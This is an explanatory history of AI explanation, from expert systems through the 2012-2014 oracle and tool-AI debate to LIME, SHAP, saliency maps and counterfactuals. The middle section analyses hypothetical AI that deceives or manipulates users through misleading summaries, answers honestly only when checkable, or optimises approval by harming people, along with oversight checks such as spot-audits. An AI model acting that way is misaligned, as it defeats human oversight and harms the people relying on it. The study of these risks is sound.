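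By then, the EES researchers had written down what they thought an explanation facility should do. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) draws on Swartout and Moore's requirements that explanations be rich, coherent and in terms familiar to the user. Moore and Paris list nine requirements.

| Requirement | What the explanation facility should do |
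|---|---|
| Fidelity | Build its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems |
| Multiple sources | Draw on definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and the record of the run |
| Naturalness | Organise single answers and whole dialogues the way people do |
| Responsiveness | Answer follow-up questions and offer alternative explanations |
| Flexibility | Have several strategies for answering the same question |
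| Sensitivity | Take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the situation and the dialogue so far |
| Extensibility | Accept new types of question and new strategies |
| Portability | Work in different fields, with help for developers who add strategies for their own |
| Adaptive capabilities | Change its strategies and learn new ones from experience with users |

REX does not meet the definition of fidelity. Neither does text that a programmer has written in advance, because nobody can ensure that it stays accurate as the system changes. But even in a system that meets the definition, fidelity conflicts with naturalness. MYCIN tested whether a patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, so a faithful explanation has to include that condition, though a natural one would omit it. XPLAIN's viewpoints favoured naturalness, which made its account of what the program did less complete.

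Naturalness also conflicts with responsiveness, a trade-off Moore and Paris themselves discuss. A planner that composes and revises a whole explanation before showing any of it can make it more polished, but does all that work before the user can show whether she is following. One that produces the explanation bit by bit can react to her sooner, but has less opportunity to improve the whole.

Portability conflicts with sensitivity because a framework for many fields can contain only general strategies, while a heart specialist may expect explanations to take a form particular to cardiology. The EES group used its framework for the Lisp advisor, for diagnosing faults in a space station and in local computer networks, and for helping doctors prescribe treatment in cardiac intensive care. The group was able to reuse a considerable number of strategies across these fields, but still expected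 some fields to need their own.

The most serious conflict may be between fidelity and adaptation. A system that learns its strategies from users' reactions will come to favour explanations they find plausible, including misleadingly selective ones.

### What users did with explanations

Teach and Shortliffe had asked doctors what they wanted. In the 1990s, researchers began to test how explanations affected users. Ye and Johnson (1995) tested three types of explanation on auditors: a rule trace, an account of the system's strategy, and a justification. *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (Darlington, 2008) reports that justification improved users' attitudes towards the system the most. This fits Clancey's criticism that MYCIN's rules left out the reasons that justified them.

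It is less clear that the auditors were better off. A justification that makes people more willing to accept correct advice may also make them more willing to accept wrong advice, and measuring attitudes doesn't distinguish these effects. The same problem affects a 1997 evaluation of CAPSULE, a system that advised British general practitioners on prescribing. Darlington cites the evaluation as evidence that a computer's advice is more convincing when it comes with an explanation.

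Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed research on how people use explanations from such systems. Darlington cites them as finding that explanation facilities can improve decisions and make users more likely to follow recommendations. Better decisions are the stronger result, because following more recommendations helps only when they are good.

Whether people ask for an explanation depends on what they need it for. Drawing on Mao and Benbasat (2000) and Arnold and colleagues (2006), Darlington writes that experts are more likely than novices to use explanations to resolve a disagreement with the system, verify its conclusion or explore alternatives, while novices are more likely to use them to learn. Novices look up definitions of terms while the system is asking questions, and consult justifications both then and after it has reached a conclusion.

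Experts also tended to prefer a rule trace shown after the conclusion, the form that most research since MYCIN had tried to improve on. This preference makes sense if they mainly want to find where they disagree with the system. An expert who already knows why calcium matters to a patient on digitalis still needs to know whether the program accounted for it.

### Why the work declined

Research on explanation continued after the mid-1980s, with Moore's planner, REX and the experiment with auditors. Confalonieri and colleagues write that interest subsided along with expert systems after that date, which fits commercial practice better than research. Southwick found in 1991 that many commercial shells (packages for building expert systems) still offered minor variations on MYCIN's traces, and that their design had no place for the knowledge that more advanced explanations required. Lacave and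 Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, concluded that real applications seldom used the research and that most expert systems of their day gave even worse explanations than MYCIN had.

The main obstacle was the work of collecting the knowledge these systems needed. XPLAIN needed a causal model and a set of principles before it could generate anything. EES added definitions, discourse strategies and a model of the user, while REX needed two knowledge bases besides the expert system's own. Very little of this made the advice more accurate. Darlington notes that rules of thumb are easier to collect and are enough for a diagnosis, so a developer has to capture the justification separately, only for explanation.

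A good reply to this was that the extra knowledge saves enough work in maintenance to justify the effort of supplying it. A developer who uses XPLAIN corrects a fact in the domain model and lets the Writer regenerate the program, instead of hunting for every rule that relied on that fact. But the developer has to build the model at the start, and saves work later only if the system lasts long enough to need changing.

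Chari and colleagues describe how growing supplies of data and computing power then moved AI from rules that people wrote to models that learn from examples. XPLAIN could justify a line of code because a person had stated the relevant facts before the program existed. But when a model learns from a million loan records how much weight to give each item in an application, nobody has stated a reason for any of the weights. A second process can still use the model's inputs and output to construct an explanation. Many of the methods researchers later developed for learned models, beginning with the extraction of rules from neural networks, took this approach.

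## The problem restated for superintelligent systems, 2012 to 2014

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s worked in fields where some people knew more than the program did. A doctor could notice that MYCIN had a fact wrong, and a car owner could check a diagnosis with a mechanic. In 2012 several writers who worried about the risks of advanced AI asked how people could rely on explanations from a system that knew far more than they did. Nobody had such a system to test, so the writers reasoned about imagined designs, often in blog posts and comments, and their evidence was a few analogies with existing software.

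### An AI that only answers questions

An oracle AI is a hypothetical, highly capable AI that acts only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea as a way to limit a superintelligent system, which would have great power to shape the future and might pursue goals that its designers had got wrong. If an oracle designed a bridge, people would still have to build it, and they could refuse. The three Oxford researchers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

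People can refuse to act on an oracle's answer, but they can only use that power well if they understand the answer. If they can't follow its design for a bridge, they have to either ignore the design or build it on trust. Someone who builds every design on trust has given the oracle most of the influence that restricting it to answering questions was meant to withhold.

### Informative accuracy

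In section 2.3 of the paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom say an oracle's answers should aim for "informative accuracy" instead of strict truth, because a strictly true answer can be useless. Bostrom gives an example in his later book *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone who asks about the outcome of the next election wants an answer like "the governor will probably win", which leaves out nearly all the detail, rather than a list of the positions and momenta of nearby particles.

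So the oracle has to simplify without distorting. The paper doesn't define "simplification" or "distortion", although a designer would have to program the difference between them. Both leave things out. The short letter that grouped the refused loan applicant's ten items was a simplification, and the one that named only the two largest was a distortion, though neither contained a false number. The letters differ in what she would infer from them, which a program can't find in the letter or in the calculation.

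If the designers tolerate too little distortion, almost no short answer qualifies, and the oracle always replies "undetermined". If they tolerate too much, it gives a plain yes or no that is false. Suppose an oracle replies "yes" or "no" only when it calculates that the answer has at least some minimum probability of being correct, and "undetermined" otherwise. A user asks 100 questions, and the oracle puts the probability of yes at 0.7 for each. With a minimum of 0.9, she gets "undetermined" 100 times. With a minimum of 0.6, she gets "yes" 100 times, and about 30 of those answers are false if the oracle's probabilities are sound.

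Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom see probability estimates as a partial solution, because an oracle that replies "0.7" avoids both failures. But this only works if the question has a definite answer. "Will this reform make the country better off?" may not have one, even for a system that can predict everyone's income for fifty years, because the answer depends on how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. A reply of 0.7 would hide that choice. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* (2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, similarly argued that it is difficult to get an oracle to "just tell the truth" about a question with no simple, straight answer, and that what the oracle includes in its reply can have large effects on the world.

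The paper also considers using a separate interpreter AI to translate the oracle's answers for people, and concludes that this would not improve security. The interpreter would have to understand the full answer, work out which parts matter to the user, and leave out the rest, so people would have to trust it as much as they would otherwise have to trust the oracle. Wick and Thompson's REX also used a second process to produce explanations, but that process relied on a description of the field that people could inspect. Nobody could write such a description for knowledge that only the oracle has. Bostrom repeats the objection in *Superintelligence*, arguing that a tool that could show people the consequences of following any of an oracle's answers would have to be another superintelligent oracle, and people would still need to know whether that one was reliable.

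In Section 3.1 of the paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also advise people to prefer questions with answers they can understand and check. They call translating an oracle's knowledge into human terms a hard problem, but they do not try to solve it.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. In the part reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. He complained that the Oxford paper, too, assumed an oracle would be an "agent trapped in a box".

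Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. More generally, he described a program that calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent would execute A, whereas a tool AI would "summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would score highly.

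Karnofsky argued that such a program has no reason to deceive anyone. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, but neither step instructs it to choose what it displays in order to maximise anything. If it needed more data, it could explain why and suggest how to collect them. He also expected it to make its reasoning transparent to people.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had already discussed the idea, and in their exchange Karnofsky wrote out a sketch of the program. It builds a scoring function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and keeps the best action. If f(A, D) is the outcome it predicts for action A from the data, the calculation is

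$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} P(f(A, D))$$

The sketch ends by running a command called "report" on the winning action. Karnofsky described it as an interface like Google Maps, which breaks the action into its parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions. This is easy for a route because drivers already know what roads and left turns are, but a plan for curing a disease may have parts that no reader has heard of.

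### The summary as nearly the whole problem

Armstrong answered Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagines people asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, one that kills everyone and one that cures all diseases and makes everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the lethal plan, but a tool AI would list both plans, and people would choose the cure.

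Armstrong first objects that the list would be much longer. It might contain plans to kill everyone with plagues, nuclear weapons or nanobots, then plans to lobotomise everyone by various means, and it might not include the good plans at all. He grants that even this list would be useful, since people could see the misunderstanding and correct the program.

His more serious objection is that people couldn't tell from reading a plan where it would lead. It would consist of instructions to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and send a certain email to a politician, or perhaps just a sequence of commands to type, with nothing labelled "kill all humans". People would have to rely on the program's summary, so "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem".

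People also can't choose a good way of summarising by having the program write several summaries and picking the best, because they don't know the full plan being summarised. A reader can judge which summary is clearest or most plausible, but not which is most faithful to the plan. Armstrong considers training the program on toy problems, where people do know the full plan, but he doubts that accurate summaries of toy plans would guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole future of humanity. That leaves spot-checks, which he thinks are better than nothing but not much of a safeguard.

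Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute came to a similar conclusion by going through Karnofsky's sketch line by line. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he calls four components "magical", meaning that nobody has said how they work: the program's understanding of what the user wants, its model of the world, its way of finding good plans without trying every possible one, and a "magical explain-to-the-user function".

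He illustrates the last with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Suppose it recommends a pawn move and the player asks why. The answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, each ending in a position with a score. If every position allowed 30 moves, looking just six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, would give

$$30^6 = 729{,}000{,}000$$

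sequences. Someone who read one every second, day and night, would finish in about 23 years. The record would be perfectly faithful and of no use to her. MYCIN's history tree was a record of the same sort, but a doctor could follow it because a consultation used relatively few rules and people had written all of them. (Roman Yampolskiy later tried to show that for sufficiently advanced systems no explanation can be both accurate and comprehensible.)

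Yudkowsky's other example is an AI that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Researchers could check the AI's claim about how the protein folds by making it and determining its shape, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he writes that people could not even verify this for themselves. But they would still not know why this shape cures cancer or what else the protein does in the body.

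### Approval, accuracy and liking

To program the report command, a designer has to specify what makes one summary better than another. Armstrong and Yudkowsky tried several criteria and asked what a very powerful search for the highest-scoring summary would find.

Armstrong considers defining a good summary by people's approval, using the criterion "humans in the future would agree that the summary was good". Depending on how the designer defines "agree", the AI might rank first a plan that kills everyone, with the summary "cure all humans". If the criterion counts objections, for instance, this plan gets a perfect score because nobody is left to object. Another high-scoring plan would have the AI take over the world and rewire people's minds until they agreed. Approval can also fail in less extreme cases, because a false summary that people find convincing gets the same score as a true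 one.

A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that the need for approval also rules out some plans. If people would refuse to carry out a plan to kill everyone, the plan would achieve nothing, so nothing would lead the program to propose it. Armstrong had already considered a similar case, a plan that begins by killing Abdul and then Beatrice. It would score badly because people would become suspicious and stop it. He concluded that the search would favour plans that people never want to stop, or don't want to stop until it is too late.

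Suppose instead that a good summary makes the user's beliefs match the program's predictions. This criterion rewards accuracy, but Yudkowsky gives a counterexample from Viliam_Bur, a commenter on the same site. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of her disease. The program replies that she won't get rid of it, that she will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that she will then take her own life, which ends the disease at no cost. Her belief that she would die soon was correct, but partly because of the report. The program can meet the criterion by changing either the user's beliefs or the facts.

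There is a less extreme problem with accuracy. Suppose a treatment has ten consequences: nine minor side effects and a serious risk of death. One summary leaves the patient with correct beliefs about all nine side effects and a false belief about the risk of death. Another spends most of its length on that risk, so that she understands it but is right about only six of the side effects. If every correct belief counts equally, the misleading summary wins by 9 to 7. The designer can give the risk of death a greater weight, w, and the better summary then wins if

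$$6 + w > 9$$

so w must be more than 3. But to set w, the designer has to know how much worse the patient considers death than, say, a dry mouth. That one is easy. For a plan that affects all of society, the designer would need weights for everything people care about. Armstrong warns that if an "objective" definition of a good summary omits something, such as human autonomy, a powerful search will ruthlessly sacrifice it. A tool AI was supposed to be safe without a complete account of human values, but the criterion for its summaries needs one.

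Finally, suppose a good summary is one that leads to a result the user likes. Yudkowsky points out that the program could then give her false information to get her to choose the outcome it scored as good. This might benefit her, as when a false story persuades a patient to take a medicine she needs, but she could no longer use the explanation to decide for herself. If the program measures how happy she is, it would score well by persuading her to take drugs that make her happy.

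Requiring a summary to pass all three tests would exclude many bad summaries, including those that people approve of only because they are false. But it wouldn't supply the missing weights, and a strong enough search would look for a plan and a summary that passed every test for the wrong reasons.

These are thought experiments, but searches do sometimes satisfy a criterion in ways nobody intended. Bostrom describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The search had to do this without a capacitor, which had seemed indispensable. The researchers first concluded that the winning design should not work, then found that it used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The experiment supports the general worry that a search can meet a criterion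 in unintended ways. It does not support the claim that a program would manipulate anyone, because the search was far too weak to model a human reader.

To manipulate people, a program must choose its summary by predicting how it will affect them. Another commenter under Armstrong's post argued that a tool AI would not do this, because it only has to report correctly which plans give the highest values of P. The reply was that this depends on P, because if P takes into account how people respond to reading the plan, the effects of the report become part of what the program maximises.

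A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* suggested avoiding this by having the program work out a plan without considering the effects of its advice, then express the plan according to predefined rules. MYCIN's English templates were rules of this kind. Nothing in the program searched for persuasive wording, so it could not tailor its explanations to flatter or mislead a doctor. But when a plan has a million consequences, fixed rules are bad at picking out the three that would make a reader reject it.

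### Whether people could see inside

Several commenters under *Tools versus agents* thought Armstrong had assumed his conclusion. They argued that his examples require long chains of inference that people cannot inspect, whereas Karnofsky had imagined a transparent and probably much less powerful system. If the email to the politician is part of a plan to kill everyone, people who can read the program's reasoning will find out, regardless of what the summary contains. One commenter noted that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read. He suggested that an AI modelled on the human brain might have an inner monologue that its operators could record, and that people could understand one AI well enough to have it monitor a more complex one.

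Another commenter used spam filters as an example. A simple statistical filter learns how strongly each word suggests spam. Nobody can understand much from the thousands of individual numbers, but people know how the filter works, why it works and what to adjust.

A commenter replied that this filter is unusually easy to understand. Nearly all other methods available in 2012 were more opaque, apart from a few simple ones such as decision trees and linear models. A support vector machine, which might filter spam slightly better, finds the best boundary between two classes of examples. People understand this procedure very well, but the boundary itself can be, in the commenter's words, "unspeakably complicated". The most capable systems since then have been neural networks, whose calculations people cannot follow step by step, and this supports Armstrong's assumption on this point.

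The commenters were still right that the attacks depend on people being unable to inspect a program's reasoning. If people could inspect it, producing a false summary would be much riskier for the program. One commenter on *Superintelligence 16* proposed checking a random part of the record of an AI's computation, so that the AI could not predict which part would be checked. Someone objected that deception would become harder to spot as tasks became more complex, and the commenter agreed that this was an open question.

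Access to a system's reasoning doesn't make it short enough to follow, though. People can inspect every line of Deep Blue's search tree, but they still need someone or something to tell them which lines matter. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, describes what can go wrong even with an honest program. Suppose an AI tries hard to do what people want, and previews the results of a plan before carrying it out. It can fit only a tiny part of the future into a conversation. If it has misunderstood what people value, it may not know that a certain detail would horrify them, and so it has no reason to mention it. The preview helps only when the AI knows that a feature of the plan might bother people but isn't sure whether it would.

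### Answers that people can check

Bostrom returned to oracles in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, where he observes that an oracle restricted to yes-or-no questions could answer with a single bit, plus perhaps a few more to express its confidence. An oracle that takes open-ended questions needs a way to rank truthful answers by how informative or appropriate they are, but he doesn't propose one. The refused loan applicant had 28 counterfactual explanations that were all true and equally short, so truth and brevity would not have been enough to choose between them.

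Bostrom's more practical suggestion is to ask questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, which works even if the oracle is untrustworthy. Factoring 8,051 by hand may take a while, but if the oracle answers 83 and 97, the user can multiply them in a minute. His own example is mathematical proof. Finding a proof may take more insight than any person has, but a simple mechanical procedure can check each step, so the user gets a justification for the answer rather than an explanation of it.

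Bostrom would also use an oracle to criticise proposed AI designs. If someone claims that a design is safe, people could ask the oracle whether it has a serious flaw and, if so, to explain the flaw in twenty words or less. A short explanation can be enough for experts to see a flaw they had missed, and they can then confirm it without taking the oracle's word. He warns against asking many such questions or reading too much detail, because an untrustworthy oracle could use plausible messages to manipulate its readers. The extra detail a user would need to understand a complicated flaw therefore also gives the oracle more opportunity to mislead her.

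Outside logic and mathematics, checking is often expensive. Bostrom suggests checking a random sample of the answers and, if all of them are correct, trusting most of the others. Suppose 5% of an oracle's answers are false. The probability that 60 randomly chosen answers all pass is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

so a clean sample of that size would be fairly strong evidence that fewer than 5% are false.

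The calculation applies only to answers people can check. Bostrom writes that a deceptive oracle might answer correctly only when it believes people could verify the answer. A perfect record on those questions would then be no evidence that its other answers were correct. He also proposes comparing several oracles that cannot communicate. If each would mislead people in its own way, they are more likely to agree on the truth than on the same lie. But they could still all make the same mistake, for example if their designers gave them the same flawed definition of a satisfactory answer. Two later research programmes, debate and eliciting latent knowledge, deal with questions whose answers people cannot check directly.

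## Explaining models learned from data, 1990s to 2021

MYCIN could replay its rules because people had written them, but a neural network learns from examples instead of following written rules. A network consists of many simple units. Each one multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a function, such as one that replaces negative totals with 0. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

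A developer can still record every step of the calculation, but the record contains nothing a person would call a reason. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. Even this network has 941 weights, so a trace of one prediction would list hundreds of multiplications, none of which would mean anything like "the organism is a rod". According to Confalonieri and colleagues, the difficulty arises because such models usually spread what they have learned over many units that work in parallel, so a single weight has little meaning on its own.

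Wachter and colleagues also point out that expert systems left much of the work to people. MYCIN's rule for Neisseria relied on people to supply the organism's shape and staining result. If a network had to determine these from a photograph, a trace of the medical rules wouldn't explain how it did so, because those rules apply only afterwards.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

In the 1990s, researchers tried to extract rules from trained neural networks. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), some methods analyzed the network's internal connections, while others treated it as a black box and studied only its outputs. Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It queries the network and builds a decision tree from the outputs.

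1. TREPAN has the network classify every training example, and uses those answers as labels in place of the true ones.
2. It finds the test that best separates the network's classes. A test can have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which is shorter than listing every combination.
3. Few training examples reach the lower branches of a tree. TREPAN therefore invents cases that satisfy the earlier tests on a branch and has the network classify them, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses each test.
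4. It then extends the branch where it could remove the most disagreement with the network.

To choose which branch to extend, TREPAN multiplies the share of all cases that reach a branch by the share of those cases where the tree's answer differs from the network's. Suppose half of all cases reach one branch, which matches the network 90% of the time, and a tenth reach another, which matches it 60% of the time. The first scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the second 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN extends the first, even though the second matches the network less often. Craven and Shavlik limited the tree to 15 tests in their experiments to keep it readable.

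They measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network gave the same answer. (Moore and Paris instead used the word for text built from the knowledge a system actually uses.) The table also includes trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
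| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On promoters, the tree and the network gave different answers about one time in seven. In those cases, the tree's explanation was for an answer the network did not give.

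Fidelity also doesn't show whether the tree and the network reach their answers for the same reasons. Suppose that in a bank's records, everyone with missed payments lives in one postcode and nobody else does. If the network uses only the postcode and the tree tests for missed payments, they will agree on every test example, and the tree's fidelity will be 100%. TREPAN has some protection against this, because the cases it invents can combine missed payments with other postcodes. But Craven and Shavlik computed fidelity on ordinary test examples, which can't reveal the difference.

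### LIME and the neighbourhood of one prediction

A short decision tree may be unable to imitate a large network on every input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed imitating the network only near the case that needs explaining. Their method, LIME, works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs.

LIME explains how a model classified an email by making thousands of copies with random words missing and running the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving each word a weight and counting copies closer to the original email more heavily. The words with the largest weights are the explanation.

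Ribeiro and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the model, x is the case, and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models. The function π_x gives greater weight to copies near x. The first term, the local error, measures how far g's answers are from f's on the weighted copies. The second, Ω, penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of words with a weight. For text, the penalty is infinite above a fixed number of words, so LIME searches for a good fit within that limit.

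In one demonstration, a model sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of test messages. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the model was right only 57.3% of the time. A second model, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the first model, even though it did worse on the websites.

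Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME's highlights showed that the classifier was detecting snow. Both examples show how LIME can help a developer, but a person would immediately recognise both flaws as absurd. A reader who sees "years at current address" highlighted in a loan decision may not suspect that it stands in for age.

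"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether LIME finds the inputs a model really uses by applying it to simple models that used at most ten words for any case. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This could be checked only because the models were already interpretable, and for a large network there is no known answer to compare with.

The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood LIME considers. Suppose a model scores any income below £40,000 as 0 and any higher income as 10, and the applicant earns £30,000. If all the copies have incomes within £5,000 of hers, they all score 0 and income gets no weight. If their incomes range up to £60,000, income gets a large weight. Wachter and colleagues found that local models' estimates of a variable's importance can vary widely even when the function has only one variable.

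Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear explanation will be faithful. Some behaviour also can't be expressed in the chosen vocabulary. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which an explanation made of highlighted patches can't convey.

### Shapley values

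LIME's designers chose by judgement how to weight the copies. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) took a more principled weighting from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats a model's inputs as the team and its output as the winnings.

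If F is the set of all inputs and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present, the share of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what i adds to the group S, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Take a model with two inputs whose output is 10 if A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. If A joins first, it adds nothing, and B then adds 10. If B joins first, A adds the 10. There are two orders, so each has a weight of ½:

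$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 0) = 5$$

A and B each get 5, and the two shares add up to the output of 10. Someone who reads "A contributed 5" will probably infer that the output without A would be 5, and may also infer that A alone would produce 5. In both cases the output would be 0.

The shares can't correct her, because very different models produce the same ones. With A and B both present, all three of these models have an output of 10:

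| Model's output | Share of A | Share of B | Loss if A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only if both are present | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 for each input that is present | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 if at least one is present | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The reader's inference is correct only for the second model. Even the sign of a contribution can mislead. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if she has both, and 0 if she has neither. Whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5, and the other then lowers it by 3, so each gets an average contribution of +1. A patient with both symptoms who is told that her cough contributed +1 would expect a lower score without it, but the score would rise from 2 to 5.

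The case for SHAP is that it is the only method of its kind with three properties. The shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every group as before. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but they don't guarantee that the shares show what would happen if an input changed, and researchers later proved impossibility theorems about what readers can infer from them. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit for the sickness score, and found that SHAP matched their answers much better than other methods did. This is evidence of plausibility because it shows that SHAP divides credit as people do. It doesn't show that people can use the shares to predict what the model will do.

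Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces it with an average over other cases. Each share is therefore a comparison with a typical case. In the ten-part loan score, the applicant's income contributed +4. If the average applicant's income contributes +5, her SHAP value for income is 4 − 5 = −1. Both +4 and −1 are correct, but the first counts in her favor and the second against her, so a letter that printed either without stating the comparison would be hard to interpret.

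### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an explanation for an image, usually a copy of it in which the brightest pixels are those that mattered most to the model. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score S for a class would change if a pixel changed very slightly:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in one input, while Shapley values divide the total output among the inputs. For example, if a model's output is 10 × A × B, and A and B are both 1, the gradient is 10 for each input, because a small change in either one changes the output by ten times as much. SHAP, with 0 standing for a missing input, gives each input 5, which is half of the total output.

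Raw gradient maps are often noisy, so researchers developed variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, one of the layers that scan an image for patterns. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that visual appeal had often guided the design of such methods. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks like a good explanation of the label "bird", so it needs to be tested by some means other than its appearance.

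### Counterfactuals for the person affected

All these methods try to describe the model. Wachter and colleagues started instead from how an explanation can help someone understand a decision about them, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argued that none of these requires an account of the model's internal logic. For example, someone refused a loan with an income of £30,000 could be told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, with everything else unchanged.

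To find such a statement, a program searches for a new case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x and has the desired output y′:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is the penalty for missing the desired output, and the program raises λ until the miss is small enough. The second, d, is the distance between the two cases. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies. A £1,000 change in income therefore adds little to the distance if incomes vary widely. This measure also favours changing a few inputs over many, which makes the result easier to read.

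The recommendations for their law-school network depended heavily on the distance d. They asked what would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. One student had earlier grades of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an ordinary distance that ignored the different scales of the two inputs, the search recommended an exam score of 20.6 and grades of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual American scale of 0 to 4. After they adjusted for scale, the search recommended grades of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 for the same student and network.

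The network also treated race as a number, 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search at first produced values such as −0.3. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to 0 and 1, the counterfactual for every black student changed their race to white. This is useless as advice but good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the facts.

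With images, the nearest case with a different label often looks the same as the original to a person, but has tiny changes in many pixels that cause the network to mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for image classifiers.

Anyone with access to the model can easily verify a counterfactual by entering £45,000 and checking whether the model approves the loan. For the model that needs both A and B, "without A, the output would have been 0" also corrects a likely misreading of the shares of 5. But a counterfactual holds only if everything else stays the same. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 also resets her years in the job, so she may be refused again.

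### Maps that survived the loss of the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that any explanation method should pass. In the first, they took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned. If a map shows what the network learned to look for, it should change as the weights are replaced.

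The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same throughout. A developer who used either of the last two methods to debug a network would have seen nearly the same map whether or not the network had learned anything.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. Adebayo and colleagues argued that if an explanation stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it didn't explain how the scans relate to the right diagnoses.

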